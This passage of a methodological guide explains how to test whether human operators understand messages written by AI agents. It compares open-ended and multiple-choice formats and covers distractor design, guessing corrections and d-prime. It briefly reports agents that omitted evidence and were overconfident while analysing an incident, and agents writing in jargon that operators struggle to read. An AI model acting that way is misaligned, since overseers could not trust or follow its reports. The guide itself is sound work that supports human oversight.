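| Spoken, follow-up after all the symbols | 86.9% |
| Spoken, follow-up after each partly correct or wrong answer | 81.8% |

Across the four methods that allow a direct comparison, follow-up questions raised the average from 61.6% to 84.1%, a statistically significant difference. Speaking instead of writing made no significant difference overall. People who spoke without follow-up questions seemed to spend little time on the symbols and to report only their first impressions.

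Brantley offers two explanations for the gain. The questions prompted people to look again, and sometimes they then understood a symbol they had missed. The questions also drew out things people had left unsaid, particularly how they would respond, which the judges required. The difference matters to a tester because readers in the first case hadn't understood at the start, while those in the second had understood more than their first answers showed. We can't tell from the experiment how much of the gain came from each.

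The design also favoured higher scores. The experimenter asked for more only when an answer was partly correct or wrong, so lucky guesses went unchecked and being asked for more hinted that something was missing. In a few cases, though, people changed a partly correct answer to a wrong one, perhaps because they felt they had to say something. The statistical analysis compared scores symbol by symbol, so it is better evidence that the effect holds across symbols than that it would hold for a different 100 people.

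Someone testing agent messages can avoid the hint by asking every reader the same neutral question after every answer, such as Brantley's "What else can you tell me about this?" Coders then give each answer two scores, one without the reader's response to the follow-up and one with it. The first score better indicates what an operator who glances at alerts would understand, and the second what an operator with time to reread them would understand.

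Speaking can still help people who struggle with the keyboard or the language. Under ISO's 2007 procedure, people unfamiliar with computers can answer aloud while the person running the test types, then check the typed text themselves. In *A comparative investigation of machine learning algorithms for predicting safety signs comprehension*, an examiner asked the questions about construction signs aloud in Persian, the participants' native language. An operator who reads English well but writes it badly could likewise read the agent's message in English and explain it aloud in their first language. A translator who hasn't seen the scoring guide could then translate the explanation for the coders.

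Another technique from symbol testing is to have readers list every meaning that comes to mind. For "cold hands", a reader might write "unwilling workers, dead authors, a bad hand at cards, outside reviewers". The list shows which wrong meanings readers consider alongside the right one, which is particularly useful in a pilot. But an operator can act on only one meaning. If coders give credit whenever the right meaning appears anywhere in the list, this reader scores as well as someone who wrote only "outside reviewers". Readers should therefore mark the meaning they think most likely, and coders should score that one.

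### Vague answers

The answer "The paper matured through a demanding collaborative process" would fit almost any message about a paper that improved, even though it sounds like an interpretation. A coder who already knows the reference reading may think it refers to the three reviewers.

To check whether a reader's answer is specific enough, the tester can show it to a colleague along with several possible meanings of the message, such as independent reviews, a merger of older drafts and a series of rejections. If the colleague can't tell which meaning the reader had in mind, the answer is too vague for full credit. The tester can also ask about the reader's own words ("What do you mean by 'process'?"), which doesn't hint at the correct meaning. If the reply is just as vague, the coders score what the reader has said.

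### Answers written by a chatbot

Online participants can paste the message into a chatbot and submit its explanation as their own. The test then measures how well the chatbot interprets agent messages, and the score will usually be too high. In their 2013 study, Yu and colleagues paid 30 cents for 20 interpretations and found one spammer and two duplicate entries when they checked the responses by hand. Fluent chatbot answers are much harder to spot than spam or duplicates.

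Lebrun, Temtsin and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting The Corruption Of Online Questionnaires By Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether people could tell if a person or an AI had written text for an online study. People were right 76% of the time, and the researchers called the automatic detectors "completely unusable". Language models have improved much since 2023, so testers shouldn't count on matching that accuracy now.

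A checker who identifies chatbot answers with 76% accuracy can discard more genuine answers than chatbot ones. Suppose 40 of 200 answers come from chatbots, and the checker is right 76% of the time about both kinds. The checker will catch about 30 chatbot answers and miss about 10, but will also throw out about 38 genuine ones. If the checker mistakes fluent writing for AI writing, the readers whose answers are discarded will also tend to be the most articulate, which distorts the score further.

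Preventing outside help works better than trying to detect it. In 2007, ISO allowed internet tests only under supervision, partly to make sure that people worked alone. A supervisor on a video call can watch the reader work and ask follow-up questions. Blocking the paste function helps less, since people can retype what a chatbot wrote. If supervising everyone costs too much, the tester can supervise a random part of the sample and compare their scores with the rest. Much higher scores among the unsupervised readers would suggest outside help, though nervousness in front of a supervisor could cause some of the gap.

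Some operators use a chatbot or a translator like Deng's to read agent messages at work. Testing them with the tool is reasonable as long as the tester labels those scores as tool-assisted and reports them separately from the scores of people reading alone.

### Language models as coders

Coding thousands of answers by hand is slow, so testers may want to use a language model. Automatic scoring of short written answers can work fairly well. *Operational Automatic Scoring of Text Responses ePIRLS* (2024) reports an average kappa of 0.755 on pupils' answers in an international online reading test, with about a quarter less manual scoring. But accuracy varied widely between questions and was lower where pupils worded their answers in more varied ways. Explanations of "a paper that ate three cold hands" will vary a lot in wording, so automatic scoring may be less accurate on them. The study used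 much weaker models than current ones, so its exact figures are probably out of date, but accuracy will probably still need checking on each question separately.

Newer models still make mistakes in related work. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) describes how investigators of the attack on Hugging Face used agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol to help with the analysis. The agents repeatedly left out evidence, made errors and were overconfident. This is only indirect evidence about coding answers, because analysing an incident that filled some 1,300 very long transcripts is far harder than scoring a two-sentence answer. But the overconfidence suggests that a tester shouldn't let the model decide which of its codes need a human check.

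A model's ratings can also be mistaken for people's. SmarterArticles attributes Emergence's figures on unintelligible messages to human reviewers, but The Insider reports that language models produced them. Those models had no readers' answers to score and were only predicting what an observer would understand. This resembles the judgement test in ISO's 2007 standard, in which people see a symbol's intended meaning and estimate how much of the population would understand the symbol. ISO uses those estimates to choose symbols for a comprehension test, and a model's predictions could similarly help choose messages to test with readers.

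A tester who does use a model as a coder should first have two people code a random sample, then compare the model's codes with theirs for each passage and each class. Overall agreement can hide the errors that matter most. If 20 of 1,000 answers are critical misreadings and the model codes half of them as merely wrong, it can still agree with the human coders 99% of the time. A second run of the same model can't serve as a second coder, because both runs are likely to make the same mistakes. A model closely related to the one that wrote the messages isn't an independent coder either, because it may treat the agents' phrases as natural and read more into a vague answer than the reader meant.

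## Running a forced-choice recognition test

Nobody has to code the answers to a forced-choice test, because the tester decides in advance which option is right. Writing the options is the hard part. Weak distractors raised scores in an experiment on safety symbols, and they can let people score well on a test of an agent's message without understanding the message or even seeing it.

### Finding distractors in the pilot answers

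Good distractors are mistakes that readers actually make, and you can collect them with an open-ended pilot. March, Perrett and Hubbard (2019), in *An evidence-based approach to distractor generation in multiple-choice language tests*, tried this method at Cambridge Assessment English, which sets exams for learners of English. They started with 27 short texts, each with five gaps that candidates had filled in with their own words. They removed misspellings and words from other languages, then took the two or three most common wrong answers for each gap and offered them as options alongside the right word. They then tried the new versions on 250 candidates.

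Of the 355 distractors, 313 attracted more than 5% of candidates and 283 attracted more than 7%, the two thresholds that March and colleagues cite for an effective distractor. An experienced question writer would probably have rejected some of the successful ones. Writers usually keep all the options in one grammatical category, but 21% of candidates chose "Tokyo" to complete "Naoko comes from ... same city", where the answer is "the".

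How often people make a mistake unprompted only roughly predicts how often they will pick it from a list. When candidates filled the gap in "I need to ask you ... some help" themselves, 15% wrote "you" and 7% wrote "about". When they could choose between those words and the right answer, "for", 2% chose "you" and 29% chose "about". Perhaps people noticed the repeated "you" only when they saw it as an option. Testers should therefore try the finished options on a second small group before the main test.

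The 5% threshold can mislead when it is applied to agent messages. If 95% of readers understand a message, the other 5% are split among three distractors, so at least two of them must fall below the threshold. In a pilot with 30 readers, 5% is also only one or two people. It is more useful to check whether the readers who answer wrongly choose all three distractors or avoid one of them.

Pilot answers about an agent's message are whole sentences, so the tester has to group the ones that make the same mistake and write one distractor for each group. A language model can also draft distractors. But Benedetto and colleagues (2025) report in *A Survey on Automated Distractor Evaluation in Multiple-Choice Tasks* that researchers don't agree on how to evaluate generated distractors, and that some evaluation methods don't match how distractors perform in real exams. Distractors drafted by a model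 therefore need to be tried with readers, just as those written by people do.

### A weak and a strong set of options

Here are two sets of options for the question "According to this message, what happened to the paper?"

| | Weak set | Strong set |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | Three independent reviewers checked the paper one after another, and each of their checks made it more accurate. | Outside reviewers checked the paper three times, and it became more reliable each time. |
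| Distractor | Somebody ate it. | Outside reviewers rejected the paper three times, and they gave franker reasons each time. |
| Distractor | It always has cold hands. | The authors rewrote the paper three times, and it became more reliable each time. |
| Distractor | Nothing. | The authors defended the paper three times, and they admitted more lies each time. |

In the weak set, the right answer has 18 words and no distractor has more than five, so a reader could choose it for its length alone. Two of the distractors are also absurd, and one contains "always", which experienced test takers know to distrust.

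In the strong set, every option has 14 words, and the distractors reuse mistakes from the scoring guide for the open-ended test. Two options mention reviewers and two mention authors. In two the paper improves, and in two people become franker about its faults, so no detail singles out the right answer. "More reliable" replaces "more accurate" because coders of the open-ended test also accept "more candid", and readers with that interpretation need an option they can choose.

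The wrong choices also show what a reader misunderstood. Someone who chooses "The authors rewrote the paper" has missed the independent check. The options about franker reasons and admitted lies represent critical misreadings.

Most of this follows standard advice. Haladyna, Downing and Rodriguez (2002), in *A Review of Multiple-Choice Item-Writing Guidelines for Classroom Assessment*, checked 31 guidelines against 27 textbooks and 27 research studies and reviews. The University of New Mexico's *Rules for Multiple Choice Items*, which summarises the guidelines, recommends options of roughly equal length and matching grammar, with distractors based on common errors. The guidelines are mainly for classroom tests, and are supported partly by agreement among textbook writers. They are a sensible starting point for agent messages, but they can't replace a trial.

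Another online summary, *Haladyna (2002)*, warns against options that repeat or resemble words in the question, because readers can match the words without understanding them. The Insider reports that agents built on DeepSeek's models used "forge-smith" for a program that makes tools for the others. Readers who only look for "forge" would be right if they chose "a program that forges tools" and wrong if they chose "an agent that forges documents". In the strong set above, all four options contain "paper", "three times" and "each time", so matching those words doesn't help.

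The position of the right answer can also affect scores. If the right answer comes second in ten of 20 questions, a reader who always picks the second option scores 50%. To prevent this, the tester can put the right answer in each of the four positions five times, in an irregular order, or use software to shuffle the options for each reader.

### Trying the questions without the passage

To find questions that people can answer without the passage, the tester gives the questions and options to people who haven't seen it. In the running example, the tester might tell them only that an agent wrote a message about a paper. If the four options are equally tempting, about 10 people in 40 will choose the right one. The chance of 16 or more choosing it by luck is under 3%, so a result that high suggests people can work out the answer from the wording or general knowledge.

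The weak set would almost certainly fail this check. The strong set might fail too, because people know that papers often go to outside reviewers and improve as a result. If it does, the tester could rewrite the options or ask about something less predictable.

Participants should come from the same reader group as those in the main test, since an experienced engineer may guess things that a newcomer wouldn't. They can't take the main test afterwards because they have seen the options. In a test with 20 sound questions, at least one will get 16 or more correct guesses by luck alone about 40% of the time, so a suspect question is worth trying on new participants before dropping it.

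### How EMTeC checked its AI-written questions

For *EMTeC*, Bolliger, Haller and colleagues (2024) recorded the eye movements of 107 native English speakers as they read texts by three fairly small language models. The researchers used 42 prompts with 14 versions of the text for each, and every version had its own four-option question, so they had 588 questions to check. They had ChatGPT write the questions, asking for short answers and for wrong answers that were not simply the opposite of the true one.

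The researchers then checked every question by hand for four faults:

- More than one option was true.
- The right answer was longer or shorter than the others.
- The question copied a whole phrase from the text.
- The question asked about general knowledge of the topic instead of the text.

They edited any question with one of these faults. They also rearranged the options so that the right answer appeared equally often in each of the four positions.

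Testers of agent messages could use the same list. But someone who has just read a text may not notice that people could answer the question without it, so testing the question on people who haven't read the text would be a stronger check for the last fault on the list. Each participant read only one version of each text, so only about seven or eight people answered each question, too few to show whether a particular distractor attracts anyone.

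This matters little for keeping people attentive while they read, which is why Bolliger and colleagues asked the questions. They state that the questions aren't meant to measure comprehension, so a high score would be weak evidence that people understand AI prose.

### Correcting a score for guessing

A raw forced-choice score includes lucky guesses. Suppose that readers know the answer to a share K of the questions and guess blindly on the rest, with m options per question. The share they get right, P, is then

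P = K + (1 − K)/m

Solving for K gives the usual correction for guessing:

K = (P − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m)

With four options and 55% correct, K is (0.55 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25), or 40%. As a check, if 40 of 100 readers know the answer and the other 60 guess, 15 of those 60 guess correctly, which makes 55 correct answers.

The formula assumes that readers either know the answer or guess blindly among all the options. A reader who can always rule out two of the four options, but has to guess between the other two, will score about 50%. The corrected score implies that this reader knows a third of the answers, although the reader doesn't know any of them.

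Weak distractors cause a similar error. If nobody would choose two of the four options, a guesser has a 50% chance of being right. A score of 55%, corrected for guessing, is then 10%, not the 40% you would get by assuming a 25% chance.

A trial without the passage gives a more realistic baseline than 1/m. If 40% of people choose the right answer without seeing the passage, the tester can use 0.40 instead of 1/m. The same 55% then becomes (0.55 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40), or 25%.

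This version still assumes that readers who don't understand the message choose as if they hadn't seen it, but the message may mislead them. If only 15% answer a four-option question correctly, the standard correction gives −13%. The tester should report that figure rather than round it up to zero, because a negative score suggests that the wording draws readers to a wrong answer.

### Testing a score against chance

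A reader who guesses on 20 four-option questions will get five right on average, but some guessers will do better. The probability of getting at least nine right is

Σ<sub>k=9</sub><sup>20</sup> C(20, k) · 0.25<sup>k</sup> · 0.75<sup>20−k</sup> ≈ 0.041

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose which k answers are right. The probability of getting eight or more is about 10%. If the tester will accept being fooled by up to 5% of guessers, a reader therefore needs nine right. Even then, about four in every 100 readers who understood nothing would reach nine.

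A reader can beat chance while having understood only about a quarter of the passages, because nine out of 20 is 45%, which falls to 27% after correcting for guessing. A reader who scores below nine may still have understood some passages. Someone who knows five of the answers and guesses the other 15 will score below nine about 46% of the time.

The calculation also assumes that guesses are independent. This may not hold when several questions cover the same passage, for example if the options in one question give away the answer to another.

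For a single question that 100 readers answer, the equivalent threshold is 33 correct answers. But people who don't understand a message may all lean towards the same option, so the score with the passage should be higher than the score from the trial without it. If 40% choose the right answer without seeing the passage, then 33% with it is no evidence of understanding.

### Measuring partial evidence with d-prime

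Readers often have some evidence for every option. In the message about the paper, "ate" might suggest damage and "more honest" might suggest improvement, so a reader could lean towards the right answer without being sure. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people tell a faint signal from noise, describes such readers with a measure called d-prime (d′).

In this model, the reader chooses the option that seems to fit the message best. How well each option seems to fit varies at random, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The average for the right answer is higher than the average for the distractors by d′. A d′ of 0 means that the reader can't tell the right answer from the distractors.

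The share of correct answers with m options is

P = ∫ φ(x − d′) · Φ(x)<sup>m−1</sup> dx

Here x is how well the right answer seems to fit, and φ(x − d′) is the probability density of x. Φ(x) is the probability that one distractor seems to fit less well than x, so Φ(x)^(m − 1) is the probability that all m − 1 distractors do. With two options, the formula reduces to P = Φ(d′/√2). A score of 76% corresponds to 0.706 on the standard normal scale, so d′ is 0.706 × √2, or about 1.

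With four options, the integral for the same d′ of 1 gives a score of about 55%. The table compares this model with one in which readers know 52% of the answers and guess blindly on the rest, which also gives a score of 76% with two options.

| Number of options | Score when d′ is 1 | Score when readers know 52% and guess the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76% | 76% |
| 3 | 63% | 68% |
| 4 | 55% | 64% |
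| 10 | 34% | 57% |

If the d′ model is right, the usual correction for guessing can mislead anyone comparing tests with different numbers of options. Under the model, 76% correct with two options and 55% with four reflect the same comprehension, but the correction converts these scores to 52% and 40%, so comprehension appears to drop by 12 points.

To see which model fits better, the tester can give some readers two options and others all four, choosing at random which distractors to remove. If the two-option score is 76%, a four-option score near 64% would support the know-or-guess model, and one near 55% would support the d′ model. The actual result may well fall between the two.

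The d′ model assumes that all the distractors are equally tempting, so absurd ones make d′ look too high. A group's d′ can also hide large differences between people. If 52 readers in 100 know the answer and the other 48 guess between two options, the group scores 76% and has a d′ of 1, even though no individual reader has a d′ of 1.

### "Don't know", "none of these" and confidence ratings

Some readers will guess when they are unsure, while others will choose "I don't know". Two readers might each know eight of 20 answers. One guesses on the other 12 questions, gets three right and scores 11. The other chooses "I don't know" 12 times and scores eight. Subtracting a third of a point for each wrong answer removes the guesser's advantage, because nine wrong answers take off three points and leave eight.

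The penalty stops being fair once readers can rule out some of the options. Someone who has narrowed four options to two gains a third of a point on average by guessing, so a cautious reader who chooses "I don't know" instead will tend to score lower.

Even so, an "I don't know" option is worth including in a test for operators. The tester can ask readers who choose it for their best guess on the next page. The initial answers show how many readers would probably ask what the message means, and the final answers allow a fair comparison with chance.

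A reader can correctly choose "none of these" without understanding the message, because the choice shows only that they rejected the other options. If the tester replaces the right answer in the strong set with "none of these", a reader who understands the message will choose it, but so will one who wrongly thinks that three agents are sharing the work on the paper. The University of New Mexico advises using the option cautiously or not at all. Testers who use it should ask anyone who chooses it what the message means, and should make it the right answer some of the time so that readers can't safely ignore it.

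Readers can also rate their confidence after each choice, such as "sure", "fairly sure" or "guessing". If readers are guessing blindly when they choose "guessing", about 25% of those answers to four-option questions should be right. If 45% are right, either readers have some evidence from the passage that they don't trust, or the options give the answer away. The trial without the passage helps show which.

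Confidence ratings are most useful for critical misreadings, because readers who feel sure of one are the most likely to act on it.

### Two options or many

Three options may be enough for most questions. Haladyna (2022), in *Creating multiple-choice items for testing student learning*, argues that writing a fourth and fifth is usually a waste of time, because they tend to be so implausible that no student would choose them. Vanderbilt University's *Writing Good Multiple Choice Test Questions* reports that questions with two, three or four wrong options differ little in difficulty, reliability or how well they separate stronger from weaker students. The number of options can vary between questions. If the pilot for an agent's message produces only two believable mistakes, the tester can write a three-option question instead of adding an implausible fourth option.

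Two-option questions are quick to read, so a test can include more of them. Haladyna recommends them for high-achieving students, who can usually narrow a longer list to one or two plausible answers. But guessing also earns higher scores when there are only two options. To score clearly above chance on 20 questions, a reader needs 15 right with two options, compared with 11 with three and 9 with four.

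A two-option question also covers only one mistake. Suppose the tester keeps only "Outside reviewers checked the paper" and "The authors rewrote the paper" from the strong set. Someone who thinks reviewers rejected the paper would probably choose the right answer because it mentions reviewers, and the tester would miss a critical misreading. The tester could fix this by writing a separate two-option question for each dangerous mistake. Each question would have to go to a different set of readers, because the right answer appears in all of them and anyone who saw two could spot the repeat.

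Longer lists of options suit tests of agents' vocabulary. In the extended matching format that Haladyna describes, several questions share one long list of options. A tester could list a dozen meanings and ask readers to find the ones for "cold hands", "cold read", "forge-smith" and "ledger remembers who". A random guess would be right about 8% of the time, and the meanings of "cold hands" and "cold read" would make good distractors for each other because both involve an independent check. Readers should be free to use a meaning more than once, so that they can't work out some answers by elimination. Someone who gets all four right knows these terms but could still misread other figurative wording, for example by thinking that a paper that "ate" three reviewers had defeated them.

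## Why the same output scores differently in the two tests

In *Comprehension of pictorial symbols*, Wolff and Wogalter (1998) tested 33 symbols using an open-ended test and two multiple-choice tests, one with plausible distractors and one with less plausible distractors. They showed the symbols with or without a photograph of the kind of place where people would see them.

Scores were on average 30% higher with the less plausible distractors than in the other two tests. That is a large effect either way: a score of 50% would become 65% if the increase is relative, or 80% if it is in percentage points. One of the other two tests was also multiple choice, so a list of options doesn't raise scores this much by itself, and much of the increase must come from distractors that people can easily dismiss.

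According to Brantley's summary, Wolff and Wogalter conclude more broadly that multiple-choice tests inflate comprehension scores and don't resemble the situations in which people see symbols. The 30% figure supports the claim about inflation mainly for tests with weak distractors, while the criticism about realism applies however good the distractors are.

Brantley also cites their paper as evidence that context affects comprehension scores. *Methodological Issues in Testing Comprehension of Safety Symbols* (Lesch and McDevitt, 2002) lists context, test method and scoring method as influences separate from the quality of the symbol. If one group gets a bare message and an open-ended question, and another gets the whole log and four options, the tester can't tell which difference changed the scores. To isolate the effect of question format, the tester has to keep the passage, the context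 and the kind of reader the same.

### The gap in school and university exams

Researchers have compared the two formats far more often in exams than in tests of symbols. Rodriguez (2003) pooled 67 studies and found a correlation of 0.67 between scores on written and multiple-choice tests. In'nami and Koizumi (2009) pooled 37 studies of reading and listening tests and found that multiple choice was easier by 0.65 standard deviations. In *Effects of response format on achievement and aptitude assessment results*, Breuer, Scherndl and Ortner (2023) described both analyses and pooled 102 studies, again finding a correlation of 0.67 and a gap of 0.65 standard deviations. The three analyses probably share some studies, so the matching results are weaker evidence than they appear.

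If scores follow a normal distribution, a gap of 0.65 means that the average multiple-choice score is higher than about 74% of written scores. But the gap varied greatly between studies, so subtracting a standard amount from a forced-choice score would not reliably predict the open-ended one. Breuer and colleagues also found signs that studies with small or unwelcome results may have gone unpublished. They found no such signs among the tests of reading and writing, where the gap was 0.66.

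The correlation measures whether the two tests rank people similarly, not whether they give similar scores. If every reader scored exactly 20 points higher when given options, the correlation would be perfect. For the 39 comparisons where they had both measures, Breuer and colleagues found almost no relationship between the correlation and the difference in scores (−0.03). Exam boards often care most about ranking, but a tester of agent messages needs to know how many readers understood, so a shift that affects everyone equally still matters.

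Part of the gap comes from comparing different questions. In Breuer and colleagues' analysis, the gap was 0.88 standard deviations when the two tests used different questions, and still 0.52 when they used the same questions and only one offered answer options. In'nami and Koizumi found the opposite pattern in reading and listening tests, so it isn't clear that using the same questions always narrows the gap.

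The newest analysis, *Very short answer questions vs. multiple choice questions in health professions education* (Sher, Arshad and colleagues, 2026), compared multiple choice with written answers of one to four words. It pooled scores from six groups of students in three studies and at first found no significant difference, but that finding depended on one group. Students in the other five groups did better with multiple choice, by 0.86 standard deviations on average, while students in the sixth did better with written answers, by 1.05. Sher and colleagues treat the sixth group as an outlier, and the investigators in that study marked the written answers by hand, which may have made the marking generous. Still, the sixth group's result shows that forced choice doesn't always give the higher score.

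### Guessing and partial understanding

Blind guessing explains part of the gap. Breuer and colleagues found a gap of 1.51 standard deviations when the closed questions were true or false, compared with 0.60 when they had four or five options. The first figure comes from only five comparisons, but you would expect a larger gap with true-or-false questions because a guesser has a 50% chance of being right.

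An experiment with Dutch medical students makes it possible to estimate how much guessing contributes. van Wijk, Janse and colleagues (2023), in *Use of very short answer questions compared to multiple choice questions*, randomly assigned students to begin a practice exam with written answers or with multiple choice. In a course on abdominal diseases, where both versions had the same 24 questions, students who began with written answers scored 51.6%, compared with 70.0% for those who began with multiple choice. If the first group had guessed blindly among four options whenever they didn't know the answer, they would have gained 48.4 × 0.25, or about 12 points. Guessing would therefore explain roughly two-thirds of the 18-point gap, leaving about 6 points unexplained.

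Partial understanding could explain the rest of the difference. A reader with partial understanding can rule out some wrong meanings but can't state the right one. For example, someone might read "A paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time" and gather only that the paper improved. Given the strong set of options from the forced-choice test, this reader can rule out the ones about rejections and admitted lies. That leaves "Outside reviewers checked the paper" and "The authors rewrote the paper", so the reader has a 50% chance of choosing correctly without knowing that anyone outside had looked at it.

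Suppose that 30% of readers understand a message fully, 40% can rule out two of the four options, and 30% guess blindly. A strict open-ended test gives a score of 30%. The expected forced-choice score is

0.30 + 0.40 × 0.50 + 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.575

or 57.5%. The usual correction for guessing lowers this to (0.575 − 0.25)/0.75, or 43.3%, which is still 13.3 points above the open-ended score. The correction removes the blind guessers' lucky answers but treats each partial reader as a third of a reader who understands.

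More generally, let F be the share of readers who understand fully and P the share who can narrow m options down to r. If everyone else guesses, the corrected score is

F + P · (1/r − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m)

With m = 4 and r = 2, the second term is P/3. If readers can narrow the options down to one, the term is P, and the corrected score counts them all as understanding the message. Absurd distractors therefore inflate even a corrected score, because a reader with almost no understanding may be able to rule out all three.

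Very different groups of readers can score 57.5% on a forced-choice test. That is the expected score if 43.3% understand the output and the rest guess at random among four options, or if only 15% understand it and the other 85% guess between two. No correction applied to the total score can distinguish these groups.

Asking readers which options they can rule out gives the tester more information. In *Coombs multiple choice*, people cross out every option they know to be wrong instead of picking the right answer. A typical scoring rule for four options gives one point for each distractor crossed out and takes away three points for crossing out the right answer. Someone who crosses out one option at random then gains nothing on average, because a three-in-four chance of winning one point balances a one-in-four chance of losing three. In the example above, 30% of readers would cross out three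 options, 40% would cross out two, and the other 30% should cross out none.

*On the equivalence of constructed-response and multiple-choice tests* (1977) compared crossing out with ordinary multiple choice and written answers among 199 eighth-grade students. It found little sign that format changed what the maths questions measured, and only weak evidence that the written verbal questions measured something different. For a test of agent messages, crossing out is useful mainly because it shows how far each reader narrowed the options. It also takes more explaining, so readers need a practice question first.

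### Options that supply the meaning

Some readers choose the right option without guessing, because seeing it makes the message clear. They may have no idea what "cold hands" means until they see "outside reviewers" in the list and realise that it fits. They understand the message by the end of the question, but an operator who sees only the message would still be puzzled.

The Dutch experiment suggests how strong this effect can be, because every student took both versions and couldn't go back to the first. This table shows the average scores in the experiment's two courses.

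| Course and test | When students took it first | When students took it second |
|---|---|---|
| Metabolism, written | 57.0% | 72.3% |
| Metabolism, multiple choice | 71.2% | 75.4% |
| Abdomen, written | 51.6% | 58.4% |
| Abdomen, multiple choice | 70.0% | 72.5% |

Students who had already seen the multiple-choice options scored 15.3 points higher on the written test in the metabolism course and 6.8 points higher in the abdomen course. Going through the questions once may have helped a little. But multiple-choice scores rose by only 4.2 and 2.5 points when students had written answers first, so seeing the options probably accounts for most of the gain in written scores. The size of the effect also depends on the questions, since it differed between the courses.

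A tester can check whether readers learned a phrase from the answer options by showing them another message that uses it. If someone who chose "Outside reviewers checked the paper" can now explain "Send the draft to cold hands before release", they have learned what "cold hands" means. That would be a good reason to give operators a glossary, but it isn't evidence that the reader could have understood the first message without one.

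### What readers leave unwritten

Open-ended scores can also be too low, because some people can't express what they know in writing and others rush. In Brantley's experiment, follow-up questions raised scores by more than the difference between the two formats in either Dutch course, although part of that gain came from people looking at the symbols again.

Motivation may matter more when people have to write. Breuer and colleagues found that achievement motivation correlated with test scores at 0.39 for open-ended tests and 0.17 for closed ones. They had only five results, and motivated people may know more, which would raise both correlations. Still, the difference is consistent with the idea that a tired or bored reader can tick a box but won't bother to write a sentence. Someone who has just explained 30 agent messages may write "paper got checked" for the next one, despite understanding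 that outsiders did the checking.

Strict scoring counts a short, partly correct answer as wrong. In the scoring example for the open-ended test, 42% of answers were correct and 30% were partly correct. If the same readers scored 72% on a forced-choice test, the gap would be 30 points under strict scoring and zero if partly correct answers got full credit. A tester who sees a large gap should recalculate the open-ended score under a more lenient rule before concluding anything about the readers.

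The match at 72% wouldn't mean that both tests measured the same thing, because lenient scoring and guessing can produce equal totals even when different readers get credit. Readers with partly correct answers may have missed the independent check, and some of them will have picked the right option by luck.

The effect of these causes varies with the length and type of answer. In Breuer and colleagues' analysis, scores on short written answers correlated at 0.81 with scores on closed tests, compared with 0.51 for other open-ended questions, such as essays. Asking "According to this message, what happened to the paper?" should therefore produce a ranking of readers closer to a forced-choice test's than asking for a full account of the message would.

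### When forced choice gives the lower score

A distractor that matches a common misreading can remove most of the benefit of guessing. Suppose 30 of 100 readers understand the message about the paper and the other 70 believe that the authors admitted to lying. If one of the four options states this misreading, those 70 will choose it, and the forced-choice score will be 30%, the same as on the open-ended test. The correction for guessing then lowers the score to 6.7%, because it subtracts for lucky guesses even though nobody guessed.

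The raw forced-choice score can fall below the open-ended score only if some readers who can write the right meaning choose a wrong option. They may change their minds when a wrong option sounds more like a careful reader's answer than the right one does.

van Wijk and colleagues also looked for students who got the written version of a question right and the multiple-choice version wrong. This was usually rare, but on one question in the metabolism course it happened to 38.5% of the students who took multiple choice first. A misleading distractor could explain it, though some questions in that course had different wording in the two versions, and students may also have reconsidered their answer by the time they wrote it.

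Generous coding also raises open-ended scores above forced-choice scores. A reader might write "The paper went through several rounds of checking and got better", and a coder might assume the reader understood that outsiders did the checking. If the reader then chooses "The authors rewrote the paper three times", the coder assumed too much, and the lower forced-choice score is more accurate.

The wording of the correct option can also lower the forced-choice score, for example if it is narrower than the answers the coders accept. When many readers write a correct answer and then choose a wrong option, the tester should reread both the answers and the options before concluding that the readers misunderstood.

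### Which format to trust

The usual argument for open-ended questions is that people don't get a list of answers at work. Sam, Hameed and colleagues (2016), in *Validity of very short answer versus single best answer questions*, make this argument about doctors, who have to reach a diagnosis without a list of options. An operator reading an alert is in the same position. Operators do sometimes choose from a fixed list of actions, such as "approve", "reject" or "ask for more information", but they still have to work out what the message means before choosing one.

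Practice can make the problem worse. *An experimental comparison of multiple-choice and short-answer questions on a high-stakes test* quotes another paper by Sam's group, which warns that students who do many past questions get good at eliminating distractors without understanding the topic in depth. Operators who take a forced-choice test every month could learn the same skill and appear to understand their agents better each time.

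In the forced-choice test, every reader who picks the same option gets the same mark, whoever does the scoring. Readers with poor spelling or limited written English don't lose marks for it, although they have to read more text. Large samples are also quick to score. Written answers can be quick to score too if they are very short. In the Dutch study, software accepted the answers on a prepared list, and a teacher then needed about two minutes per question to review the rest for more than 300 students. Interpretations of agent messages are longer and more varied, so coding them takes much more work.

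Other evidence suggests that format makes little difference to how well a test works. Schult and Sparfeldt (2016) analysed two large international tests, one of reading and one of mathematics. Multiple-choice and written questions were about equally reliable overall, and among German pupils they correlated almost equally with school grades (about 0.5). Multiple-choice questions were more precise for average readers, while written questions were more precise for weak and strong readers. Schult and Sparfeldt conclude that cost should count when choosing between the formats.

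In contrast, *Do Constructed-Response and Multiple-Choice Questions Measure the Same Thing?* found that introductory economics students' written answers carry information that their multiple-choice answers don't. The part of their written scores that multiple-choice answers couldn't predict was related to how well they did on a later exam in the course and in other courses. Some of this relationship may reflect a general ability to write good exam answers, which would help in other courses too.

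Both findings concern differences between students, and a format can rank students very well while overstating how many of them know the answer. The open-ended score is the better estimate of what share of operators would understand a message unaided, provided that readers have a fair chance to explain themselves. Forced choice is more useful for checking whether readers fall for particular misreadings, or for testing many messages quickly.

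When a forced-choice test compares two versions of a message, the options may help readers of one version more than readers of the other. Suppose a rewrite lets 20% of readers rule out two wrong answers on a four-option question instead of guessing blindly. The score rises by 5 points, even though no more readers can say what the message means. The tester should confirm such a gain with open-ended questions before reporting that the rewrite is easier to understand.

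### Giving the same readers both tests

Each reader can take both tests on the same passage, as long as the open-ended question comes first. The order matters because, as the Dutch results show, options do much more to help people write answers than writing does to help them choose. A practical sequence has three steps:

1. The reader writes what the message means and what they would do next.
2. The reader answers the neutral follow-up question from the open-ended test.
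3. The reader sees the options and chooses one, without being able to change the earlier answers.

The follow-up separates readers who understood the message but wrote too little from those who needed the options to understand it. If someone mentions outside reviewers in the follow-up, the idea can't have come from the options, because they haven't seen them yet. When a test has several messages, readers should finish the written questions on all of them before seeing any options, because the options for one message may explain a phrase in another.

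The combination of answers then narrows down what happened.

| Written answer | Choice | Likely explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The reader understood the message unaided. | Whether the written answer is specific |
| Wrong or missing | Right | The reader guessed, understood partly, learned from the options or wrote too little. | The follow-up answer and the reader's confidence |
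| Right | Wrong | A distractor misled the reader, the right option is badly worded or the coder was generous. | The wording of the answer and the options |
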